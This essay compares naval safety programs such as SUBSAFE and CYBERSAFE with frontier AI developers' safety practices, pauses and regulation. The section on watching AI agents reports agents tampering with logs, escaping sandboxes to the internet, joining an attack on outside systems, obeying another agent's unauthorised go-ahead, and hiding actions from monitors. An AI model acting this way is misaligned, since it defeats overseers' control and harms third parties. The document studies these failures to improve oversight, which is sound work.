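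The writer's practical argument is stronger. Leaders can give steady attention to only a few goals, so a careful culture has to be among a company's top three priorities, and the writer suspected that AI companies ranked it closer to seventh. Pausing work is particularly hard because managers don't know what to do with idle staff, employees worry about losing their jobs, and researchers who disagree can take their knowledge to a competitor.

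Anthropic's experience in the spring offers a partial answer. The company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month while the tasks' owners tested and fixed them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks. Each flagged task had to be repaired and pass a new certification before it could be used in training again, much like a submarine part after re-entry.

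That same month, before any of its incidents were known, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

A company can therefore write and enforce new procedures within weeks, but getting people to use them carefully seems to take longer. Even after this effort, Anthropic found that some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms. The security campaign had also largely overlooked outside evaluations, which had an open connection to the internet and were where the July incidents occurred.

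### Rules that people learn to ignore

Bringing in naval rules could also make things worse. If a rule doesn't fit the work, people break it to get their jobs done. When nothing bad happens, they keep breaking it, and soon they break useful rules too. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this the normalisation of deviance.

Discipline can lapse even when the work is dangerous. A forum commenter wrote that highly trained scientists at his wife's laboratory, who wore protective suits to study viruses that cause serious illness, put off changing filters and worked through the night without proper sleep. This is a second-hand story about one laboratory, but the naval nuclear program has had similar trouble. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on USS Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records.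 In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear program for cheating on qualification exams.

AI research seems especially likely to end up with bad rules. A researcher training a new kind of model may not know what normal behaviour is, whereas a reactor operator knows which temperatures are normal. Most of the research can't follow a checklist, and if a company required one, researchers would probably tick many of the boxes without checking anything meaningful.

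This is a good reason to limit naval rules to the parts of the work that repeat. Opening a network connection, starting a run, responding to an alarm and restarting after a fault are operations, and the right way to do them changes much more slowly than the right way to choose an experiment, which is research. The companies' own reports from the summer are mostly about operational mistakes.

Even there, a company should keep its list of rules short. One proposal from the forum discussion is to separate the rules that matter from those that mainly protect the institution from blame. Staff could also measure how often people break each rule. If engineers routinely skip a check, managers need to find out whether the engineers are careless or the check is useless, then enforce it or drop it.

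### Qualifying and watching AI agents

The naval habits were developed for human operators. At some developers, AI agents now write most of the code, and OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Nobody can watch that many agents directly, the way a ship's officer can watch a few sailors.

Suppose a company has 30,000 agents running at once and one person can follow 20 of them. Watching them all would take 1,500 people on duty at all times, or about 6,300 employees working 40-hour weeks. The company would instead use software to watch the agents and call a person only when something looked wrong.

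The number of staff needed then depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the software raises one false alarm for every 1,000 hours of agent work, 30,000 agents working at once would produce 30 an hour. If each took half an hour to handle, the limit in OpenAI's new rule, the company would need 15 people on duty at all times. If false alarms were ten times as common, it would need 150. With fewer people, it would have to pause a lot of harmless work or let staff clear alarms with little scrutiny, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

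Software that watches agents may also share their faults. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol usage to analyse them. The model made errors that took them a while to notice, and it often accepted the agents' own view of events. It had also taken part in the attack, whereas a navy would not ask a sailor involved in an accident to run the inquiry. They saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but weren't confident they would have caught it.

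The agents also tampered with records in about 7% of the study's transcripts, so that the log did not match what had happened. The cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, though they may have missed subtler ones. On a ship, the people on watch keep the log themselves, but agents' logs need the kind of storage OpenAI has proposed, which can't be altered.

Qualifying AI models is easier than qualifying sailors in one way. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a company could test one version thoroughly and then run thousands of copies, whereas the Navy has to train each sailor. But the copies also have the same weaknesses. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. A naval crew is safer partly because its members are different people, and one may notice what the others have missed.

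An agent's qualification would also have to apply only to the harness and instructions it was tested with. OpenAI found that in this kind of test its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they used ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic now gives it a hacking task with a faulty setup and no solution within the rules, to see whether it goes out of bounds. This promising test resembles a naval drill in which the equipment fails and the right response is to stop. As with other tests, though, the model might recognise that it is being tested.

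The nearest naval precedent for agents writing code is a trainee operating real equipment while a qualified sailor stands beside her and remains responsible. A named engineer could be responsible for an agent's changes in the same way. But this works only if the engineer can keep up with the agent and still understands the code. Engineers who stop writing code may gradually lose the ability to spot bad changes, so the company would have to keep testing its engineers as well as its agents.

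Agents also need rules about whom to obey, just as sailors learn which officer can give which order. During the attack, one agent hesitated because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had permission. OpenAI says it is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

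A few agents came close to forceful backup. They called the attack unethical and refused to join, and some interfered to stop the transfer of private data. But in the examples OpenAI published, none of them told a person. OpenAI now rewards its models for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken. It could also give agents a direct way to report one another to the staff on call, and run drills to see whether they do.

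## What happened when others copied the naval programs?

The Navy has applied SUBSAFE's methods to computers twice, first to the software that steers its submarines and later to its networks. NASA and the American nuclear power industry have arrangements that resemble parts of the naval programs. The program for steering software stayed closest to the original, probably because it covers a small system with one function. The others ended up with less power to refuse something unsafe.

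### Certifying a submarine's controls

On older submarines, mechanical and hydraulic links connected the controls to the rudder and the diving planes (fins that tilt the submarine up or down). On a fly-by-wire submarine, the sailor's order goes to computers, which work out how to move the rudder and planes. A software fault could send the submarine into a dive or stop the crew from pulling out of one.

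The Naval Sea Systems Command decided that this technology needed its own certification program and issued a manual of requirements in 2004. According to Schaffer, the program seeks "maximum reasonable assurance" (a phrase from SUBSAFE) that the control system will not cause an accident or keep the crew from recovering from flooding or a jammed control surface.

The boundary includes "flight critical components", the electronics and software that process safety-critical functions and data. Contracts for these parts require special controls to ensure that the right part arrives. The parts have separate codes for the Seawolf, Virginia and Columbia classes, so the Navy is applying the program to its newest submarines as well as older ones.

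Most of SUBSAFE's features seem to have survived. NAVSEA lists the fly-by-wire manual beside the manuals for SUBSAFE and deep-diving equipment. Schaffer describes a safety culture that includes objective quality evidence, audits, personal accountability and SUBSAFE's three-way division of authority. The yearly SUBSAFE training also covers the fly-by-wire and deep-diving programs and ends with an exam everyone must pass.

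Records of materials are less useful for software, though. Schaffer describes a supplier that delivered an alloy with too little aluminium after changing how it melted the metal. The Navy used hardness tests and statistical studies to gain reasonable assurance that none of the suspect batches were in critical places. Every submarine running the same version of a program has the same bugs, so there are no good and bad batches to tell apart, and even a perfect record of which version the yard installed won't reveal the bugs.

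The Navy therefore also needs evidence about the design. Schaffer's recent lessons include hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could cause harm. He also notes that a computer's behaviour affects how people respond, so a controller could work as specified and still mislead the crew.

Schaffer doesn't explain how the Navy retests the controls after a software update. Under SUBSAFE's re-entry control, any change inside the boundary would need a record and a retest. Retesting should be practical for software that takes a limited set of orders and sensor readings and moves a few control surfaces. The program's stated hazards are flooding and jammed controls, and Schaffer doesn't discuss attackers tampering with the software.

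This is an encouraging precedent for certifying the simpler software around an AI model, such as the program that caps an agent's spending or closes off a test network. It is much less encouraging for certifying the model itself, because nobody can list everything a frontier model might do.

### CYBERSAFE and the Navy's networks

About a decade later the Navy tried something much broader with its information technology. Engineers at the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) had set up a cybersecurity office after Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. According to NAVSEA, they modelled their work on SUBSAFE. In April 2015, Breaking Defense's *Navy Rolls Out CYBERSAFE* reported that a task force was about to present the head of the Navy with a plan to overhaul information technology as thoroughly as SUBSAFE had overhauled submarine safety.

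The early plans for CYBERSAFE followed SUBSAFE closely. A US Navy schedule called for the program to develop certification audits and functional audits by October 2015. SUBSAFE uses certification audits to check a particular submarine and functional audits to check a facility's procedures. In a trial run, the Navy reviewed whether program managers could identify, develop and certify CYBERSAFE solutions and modify systems already in service. It also published technical standards on subjects such as vulnerability scanning and continuous monitoring, and wanted them written into contracts.

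Deciding which systems to cover was harder for CYBERSAFE than for SUBSAFE. CYBERSAFE was meant for a subset of the most important systems, but the US Navy's *Chief of Naval Operations Cybersecurity Safety Program* (2018) covered mission-critical industrial controls and the computers built into ships and weapons, as well as ordinary information technology. An engineer can ask whether a pipe's failure would let the sea into a submarine, but an attacker may reach a critical computer on a network through an unimportant one, so a program that covers only the critical computers can leave that route unprotected.

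Unlike the sea, attackers also look for weaknesses, so a network can become unsafe when someone discovers a flaw, even if nobody has changed it. CYBERSAFE therefore heavily emphasized surviving and recovering from attacks. The US Navy prioritized funding for control points that could isolate part of a network after a break-in, and compared them to a ship's watertight compartments. The Navy could also cut some connections in advance if it expected an attack.

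Certification also conflicts with software updates. A sound valve can usually be left alone safely, but attackers can exploit a known software flaw until it is fixed. If each repair had to wait weeks for a new certificate, certification could make the network less secure.

The policy that followed in November 2016 contained much less of SUBSAFE than the early plans. The US Navy's *Department of the Navy Cybersecurity Safety Program* (2016) is a three-page instruction that applies to the Navy and the Marine Corps. It covers critical systems throughout their lives, including those already in service, but has no rule on when an update needs a new review. It compares with the fly-by-wire program as follows:

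| SUBSAFE feature | Fly-by-wire program | CYBERSAFE under the 2016 instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Certification boundary | Flight-critical electronics and software | Mission-critical information technology, which each service identifies |
| Independent technical authority | Kept | Not mentioned. The offices that manage programs carry it out, in coordination with the engineering commands. |
| Objective quality evidence | Kept | Not mentioned, and neither is certification |
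| Personal accountability | Kept | Each service names a "responsible agent" for the program as a whole |

The instruction directed the services to write their own more detailed rules, which may have filled some of these gaps. But it left the work to offices that also have to deliver systems on time, and it gave no one else the power to stop them.

The Navy did try to give CYBERSAFE influence over purchasing. Federal News Network reported that a new cybersecurity organisation would run the program, with guidance from the Chief of Naval Operations and the Navy's acquisition chief. The officer in charge thought this would give him "some levers", because he otherwise had no direct tie to the commands that buy equipment. Rickover also drew authority from two organisations, but he could refuse to accept a reactor.

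CYBERSAFE is no longer a separate program. The Navy's 2018 instruction is inactive, and *U.S. Navy Cybersecurity Program* (2023) merged CYBERSAFE into the general cybersecurity program that November, keeping the goal of "maximum reasonable assurance." The merger doesn't prove that CYBERSAFE failed, since one process may work better than two, especially if security staff were filling in similar forms for both. But CYBERSAFE lost the separate identity that SUBSAFE has kept for more than sixty years.

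The results are also hard to judge from outside, because a navy can conceal a break-in more easily than the loss of a submarine, and it may not know about every break-in. Schaffer's slides quote Rickover's warning that good ideas, once in place, can be "easily overturned or subverted through apathy". Schaffer also lists shrinking budgets, staff changes and short memories as threats to SUBSAFE itself.

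An AI company that tried to certify every model, tool and internal network at once could expect similar trouble. It would probably do better to start with the few systems that contain its most capable models, and give someone the power to keep any that is uncertified switched off. It would also need a fast route for emergency repairs, so that staff could fix a dangerous vulnerability immediately and restrict the model's access until they had finished the full tests.

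### Does the Navy certify AI?

The Navy appears to have no equivalent of SUBSAFE for systems that learn their behaviour from data. Two reports from the Naval Postgraduate School explain why one would be hard to create, though neither is official policy.

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) explains that engineers check ordinary software by comparing what it does with a specification of what it should do. A learned system often has no complete specification to test against, because its behaviour comes from training.

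One remedy is to define limits within which any behaviour would be safe, then show that the system can't exceed them. Kroll and Berzins think this could close part of the gap, though it rests on assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true. In 2022 they called the existing assurance cases for AI "ad hoc". They also warned against relying on a human supervisor, who may tire of false alarms, trust the machine too much or lose the skill needed to take over.

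As of June 2026, the Defense Department still lacked structured methods for developing, managing and testing limits on an AI system's behaviour, and this gap inhibited safety certification, according to Fasano and Silva's *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2026). The paper discusses underwater drones that may work for long periods out of contact with their operators. Fasano is a submarine officer with more than 35 years in the Navy, and Silva has been chief engineer for Virginia-class submarines at a Navy research centre.

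Most military requirements describe what a system must do. Fasano and Silva want programs to give equal attention to "negative requirements", which describe what it must never do. For example, a drone might have to map a stretch of seabed without ever entering a foreign port. Engineers would derive each prohibition from a known hazard or policy, connect it to the part of the system that enforces it, and test it in realistic scenarios.

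A separate piece of software, called a sidecar, would enforce the limits. The mission software could change as often as necessary while the sidecar's limits stayed the same. For example, if an update gave the drone a better way to plan its route, the sidecar would still block a route into the port, and the Navy would test the new version against the old prohibitions before using it.

This is a promising way to adapt the fly-by-wire approach because strict certification could concentrate on the sidecar. But the proposal is untested. Fasano and Silva drew on existing literature and worked through a representative program on paper, but did not build the system or measure its performance.

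It also works best for prohibitions that a computer can check. A sidecar with reliable navigation can tell whether a drone is about to enter a port, but it would have much more trouble telling whether a chatbot was about to mislead someone. Even the rule about ports would offer little protection if the drone's AI could alter the sidecar or its position data.

### Mistakes made before the software reaches the crew

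Copying the habits of a good submarine crew would also leave out many decisions that affect safety. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that research on high-reliability organisations, including studies of nuclear carriers and submarines, looks mainly at what armed forces do once they have their software and overlooks the years when officials set the requirements and contractors write the code. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that traced 70–90% of safety-relevant decisions to the early concept stage.

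Militaries often develop software through a "waterfall" process, in which developers finish each stage before starting the next and operators try the product near the end. Ding thinks this causes accidents because the controls may confuse operators, developers may miss hazards that operators would have noticed, and faults may be too expensive to fix by the time anyone reports them.

One of his clearest examples is a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept a missile during the Gulf War in 1991. The missile hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The longer the Patriot's computer ran, the less precisely it tracked missiles. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Better discipline at the battery would not have corrected the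 developers' mistaken assumption about how the Patriot would be used.

Ten sailors died in 2017 when the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations identified problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. The fly-by-wire program was already more than a decade old, but it covers only submarines.

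Ding supports his argument with detailed studies of three accidents, including the McCain's, and one success. In the successful case, developers repeatedly improved software for the 2021 Kabul airlift in response to user feedback. Four cases can show how early decisions contribute to accidents but not how often, since many systems built the old way may never have had an accident.

Ding's criticism applies more to people who borrow naval culture than to the programs themselves, since Naval Reactors directs the design of its plants and SUBSAFE's requirements begin with design. His remedy fits poorly with SUBSAFE, because a certificate is easiest to maintain when the product stays the same, and he wants developers to keep changing the product as users find problems. He accepts that the older, step-by-step process may suit hardware.

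Frontier developers already change their products constantly, so they avoid some of the faults of waterfall development. They can still make mistakes that their on-call staff will never fix, such as OpenAI's use of hacking tasks that no model had solved. An AI version of SUBSAFE would therefore have to include the people who design training tasks and tests, and give the staff who later monitor the models a say in that work.

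### NASA and the nuclear power industry

In December 2002, less than two months before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, a NASA team studying SUBSAFE suggested that the agency consider the Navy's organisation for checking compliance. The accident board went further in 2003, recommending an independent authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA gave specialists technical warrants like the Navy's, but soon moved most of the authority to engineering managers at its field centres. Engineers could still object without going through project managers, but they did not get the final say. In 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin launched it anyway, and the crew came home safely.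 The two officials did not appeal, partly because the astronauts could have taken refuge on the space station. An AI company would probably also find it much easier to let its safety officer object than to let the officer overrule the chief executive.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) followed the naval programs less closely. American nuclear companies founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of USS Nautilus. INPO kept the Navy's emphasis on training and peer inspection, but it had neither Naval Reactors' control over design nor SUBSAFE's power to withhold a certificate, and binding rules remained the government's job. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, David Victor, a policy scholar who sits on INPO's advisory board, said the companies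 were "hostages of each other" because one bad operator could destroy public confidence in them all.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article in Live Science, Bhardwaj applies the same reasoning to AI. If one company releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, its rivals may treat this as permission to do the same. Bhardwaj still considers government regulation essential, but he thinks the companies could learn from the nuclear industry and act before an accident destroys their credibility.

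Victor had made a similar case a month earlier in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He warns that inspectors who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. Nuclear companies lend INPO their own experts, but he doubts that AI companies would part with key staff or risk exposing their secrets. He would instead hire engineers who care about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay.

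He also thinks companies regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will otherwise regulate them, and that this threat has lost credibility in AI. The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June suggests that the government can still act, but without a public standard, companies could learn little from the threat about how to behave better.

INPO's recent trouble recruiting new companies may be the best guide to what an AI version would face. Membership is voluntary, but until recently every operator had joined. Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*, citing E&E News, reports that only one of nine new nuclear companies had signed up. An AI institute might attract the large developers, which have reputations to protect, but miss a smaller company that released a dangerous model. The large developers would then lose public confidence too,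 without having had a chance to inspect the model.

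## Can the naval model survive commercial competition?

Unlike a nuclear start-up, which can opt out of INPO, a Navy shipyard can't opt out of inspections. It also loses much less by waiting for an inspection than an AI company would, because a competitor may release a better model while the AI company holds its own back. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still paused some of their work, but usually briefly, and each decided for itself when to resume.

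### Who pays while a submarine waits

The US Navy is the only customer for American nuclear submarines. Two private shipyards, Electric Boat and Newport News, build all of them, and one company, BWX Technologies, makes the reactors. The price of a submarine includes the cost of inspecting it, and the Navy often pays part of any overrun. If an inspector finds a bad weld, the yard may lose some profit, but the Navy can't take its order to a cheaper yard with lower standards.

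Delay still hurts the fleet. USS Boise lost its permission to dive in 2017 because no shipyard had been free to overhaul it, and it then spent years at a pier. The delay was an embarrassing waste, but no competitor could take over the submarine's missions and budget.

### The race with the Soviet Union

Rivalry with the Soviet Union put pressure on safety in the Navy. The Navy sent Scorpion to sea without the full SUBSAFE work because it wanted more submarines available. But it kept both Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE throughout the Cold War, and the kind of race it was in made them easier to keep.

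Losing a submarine weakens a navy against its rivals, as when Thresher sank and the U.S. Navy lost a new ship and a trained crew, to the Soviet Union's advantage. An AI company, by contrast, may keep most of its customers after its model harms people who don't use it.

The race with the Soviet Union was also slow. Designers expect a modern Virginia-class submarine to serve for 33 years, and a two-week delay is about 0.1% of that time. If the Soviets had taken the lead, Congress would probably have spent more on submarines, whereas an AI company that falls behind can lose the revenue that pays for its safety work.

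The US and Soviet navies were racing each other, which gave both an incentive to be careless, but they responded differently, and the Soviet safety record was much worse. In 1961 the reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks. Three more Soviet nuclear submarines, K-8, K-219 and Komsomolets, sank after fires or explosions between 1970 and 1989.

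### Seven weeks in the lead

Frontier developers compete on a much shorter timescale. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, changed leaders 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. Leading the index doesn't guarantee leading in sales, since customers take time to switch and may care more about price. But a developer that delays releasing a finished model for two months could easily find that a competitor has a better one by then.

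Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional, explains why delaying a release matters financially. A frontier model is enormously expensive to train, and the developer recovers a significant part of that cost in the few months after release, before newer models overtake it, competitors offer something similar, and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay leaves the developer less time to sell the model at higher margins.

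If the profitable period were six months, a two-week wait for a missing test would take up 8% of it. Ball gives no figures, and he was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, but the reasoning is sound as long as rivals keep releasing models during the delay. If everyone had to wait two weeks, the profitable period would start later but wouldn't get much shorter.

Developers also have to keep paying some bills when they stop work. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, Anthropic reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion before it sold shares to the public in November. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter, when it took in $16.8 billion. Much of the money is for computing that Anthropic must pay for even if it doesn't use it. Safety work adds to developers' expenses. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей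 по соображениям безопасности* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves. A shipyard could include such costs in its price to the Navy, but OpenAI has to recover them from customers who can switch to a competitor.

Anthropic could nevertheless afford a short delay. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had spent very little of the money it had raised and held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The government suspended Anthropic's best models for nearly three weeks that summer, and third-quarter revenue still grew 45% over the previous quarter. Anthropic's managers may worry more about falling behind competitors than about running out of money.

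Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in adopting the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is very real. This probably works best for practices that are inexpensive to copy, unlike a long pause.

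### A dropped pledge, then several pauses

A shipyard can't skip a pressure test just because a foreign yard skipped one, but Anthropic has made some of its safety commitments depend on its competitors. It used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company had already left itself a smaller exception. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability level without them.

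The argument for making a pause conditional is serious. In a LessWrong commenter's example, a company believes AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it, but only 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But every developer can assign itself the 80% figure, so the argument could lead all of them to keep building.

Anthropic was holding a model back at about the time it dropped the pledge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the company's promises, reports that it withheld Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". More delays followed at both companies:

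| Start, in 2026 | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| 20 September | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Work resumed on 1 October |
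| Late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it | A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by early December |
| November | Anthropic's pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Still on hold in early December |
| November | General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | No end date | Still on hold in early December |

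The companies made all these decisions themselves. OpenAI paused training twice after its agents escaped, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay, which was meant to give staff time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

Before restarting advanced AI training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's admission that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and announced the restart three weeks later.

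METR and Redwood Research separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both groups it had fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. The Navy, by contrast, audits a shipyard's repairs before the crew relies on them.

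### Was Anthropic's delay a real pause?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's declared six-week pause delayed pretraining. As Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original start date and won't see the actual one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on the later stages anyway.

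The best evidence that something changed is in Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to give investors before selling shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the October filing disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, probably the same one. Anthropic also warned in the filing that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The disclosure is more credible than an essay because a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus.

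The delay was also narrow and did not stop development completely. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even a complete stop of six weeks in a year would leave Anthropic advancing about 77% faster than a year earlier.

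Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day of the announcement. But a major stock index was adding the company that day, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares, and the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

One of OpenAI's training pauses lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, although its largest run was delayed for longer. Anthropic's delay was still under way in early December, and Amodei said the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. If it ends after the six-week minimum, it will have been slightly shorter than the median time a leader stays in front. Anthropic's four months with Mythos are better evidence that a developer will give up a lead. A harder test would be a safeguard that took a year to develop while a rival was ready to release.

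### Rules for every developer

A law that applied to all frontier developers would keep competitors from taking a developer's customers while its product is delayed. Of the conditions that support the naval model, this is the one AI developers most obviously lack. Electric Boat and Newport News both have to pass SUBSAFE inspections, so neither gains an advantage by skipping one.

Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could also block a developer from training or releasing a model with dangerous capabilities until its safeguards were adequate. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is imposing a similar wait on itself, but for only 14 days.

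The difference between those two figures roughly indicates how much competition reduces caution. Anthropic thinks the whole industry should wait at least four times as long as it is willing to wait alone. It may have other reasons for starting with a short wait, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, and the company exempts alignment, security and safety work from the wait.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but businesses that make many small custom models can't. This is a good objection to a rule that covers every model, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The narrower rule would, however, leave out small models that people can download and strip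 of their safeguards.

The main difficulty is that the rules don't exist. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that as of early December, Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slowdown. Thezvi supports much of the plan but worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that an unwilling company could meet the risk-report requirement without being honest in spirit. A law would remove the competitive penalty for waiting only if it made every company actually wait.

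### An agreement to slow down

If Congress doesn't act, the developers could agree on a pace among themselves. Such an agreement would create the same condition that a law would, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less.

On 12 September Anthropic's Amodei called for the industry to coordinate, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

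The plaintiffs still have to prove that an essay and some approving replies amounted to an agreement. At the end of October, the two sides were arguing over whether SpaceXAI could separate its case and take it to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

Narrower safety cooperation is probably legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that companies may generally share technical information about cyber threats. Current and former antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need a special exemption to work together on safety. But the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks an agreement to slow innovation would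 be hard to defend because it is close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits. The White House accord that the companies signed in September gave them no immunity.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to mediate the discussions or at least enable them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the big companies from new competitors.

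The two submarine yards share construction of the same submarines, but their customer approved the arrangement and decides how many it wants. AI companies that coordinated would be deciding the pace of development for their customers. An agency that set the pace and checked that every company kept to it would have a better claim to be acting for the public.

Mengesha suggests a more modest form of coordination. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control, and each developer would file a plan stating what would make it act and what it would do. Companies that knew their rivals' plans would have less reason to fear stopping alone. This could help in an emergency without setting the pace of normal development, but each plan would still be a promise that the company could withdraw, as Anthropic has done with a promise before.

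### The government as a customer

The government could also try to recreate the Navy's position as a buyer. Ball suggests that it might buy models only from companies with a safety certificate, and Mengesha would tie eligibility for government contracts to the quality of a company's plans. Contracts could also pay for the required tests and monitoring, so that the state would bear the cost of safety, as it does in the Navy's case.

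Washington has far less power over these sellers than the Navy has over its shipyards. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer when the Pentagon banned it, but its revenue still grew to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the dispute was serious enough for the company to list it among the risks to its business.

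Ball expects other buyers to make the condition stronger. He thinks few large corporations would want models from an uncertified developer, and regulated businesses such as banks would want them least. If he is right, a certificate could become necessary in practice without a law requiring it. The danger is that a buyer with this much influence might use it to get a product sooner, as the Navy did with Scorpion.

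### Liability, insurance and bonds

Liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause to others, so they would suffer from their own mistakes, as the Navy does. With insurance, a careless company would pay higher premiums even before anything went wrong.

Amodei wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI regulations. He also thinks liability alone can't ensure safety, and thezvi agrees. Ball would consider rewarding certified companies with some protection from lawsuits, which has the same drawback as a cap on damages.

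Anthropic told investors that it could be sued over harm caused by its models and might not be able to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Mengesha's proposal includes bonds, which deal better with competition. A developer would deposit money and lose it if it failed to act when its own stated conditions for acting were met, even if nobody was hurt. Losing the bond would have to cost more than the delay it was meant to enforce. California's largest fine, $1 million per violation, would be far too small, since Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

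### Rivals abroad

None of these remedies would automatically bind a Chinese developer. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay equals about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Two of his proposed 60-to-90-day waits in a year would total four to six months, although the companies could do other work while they wait.

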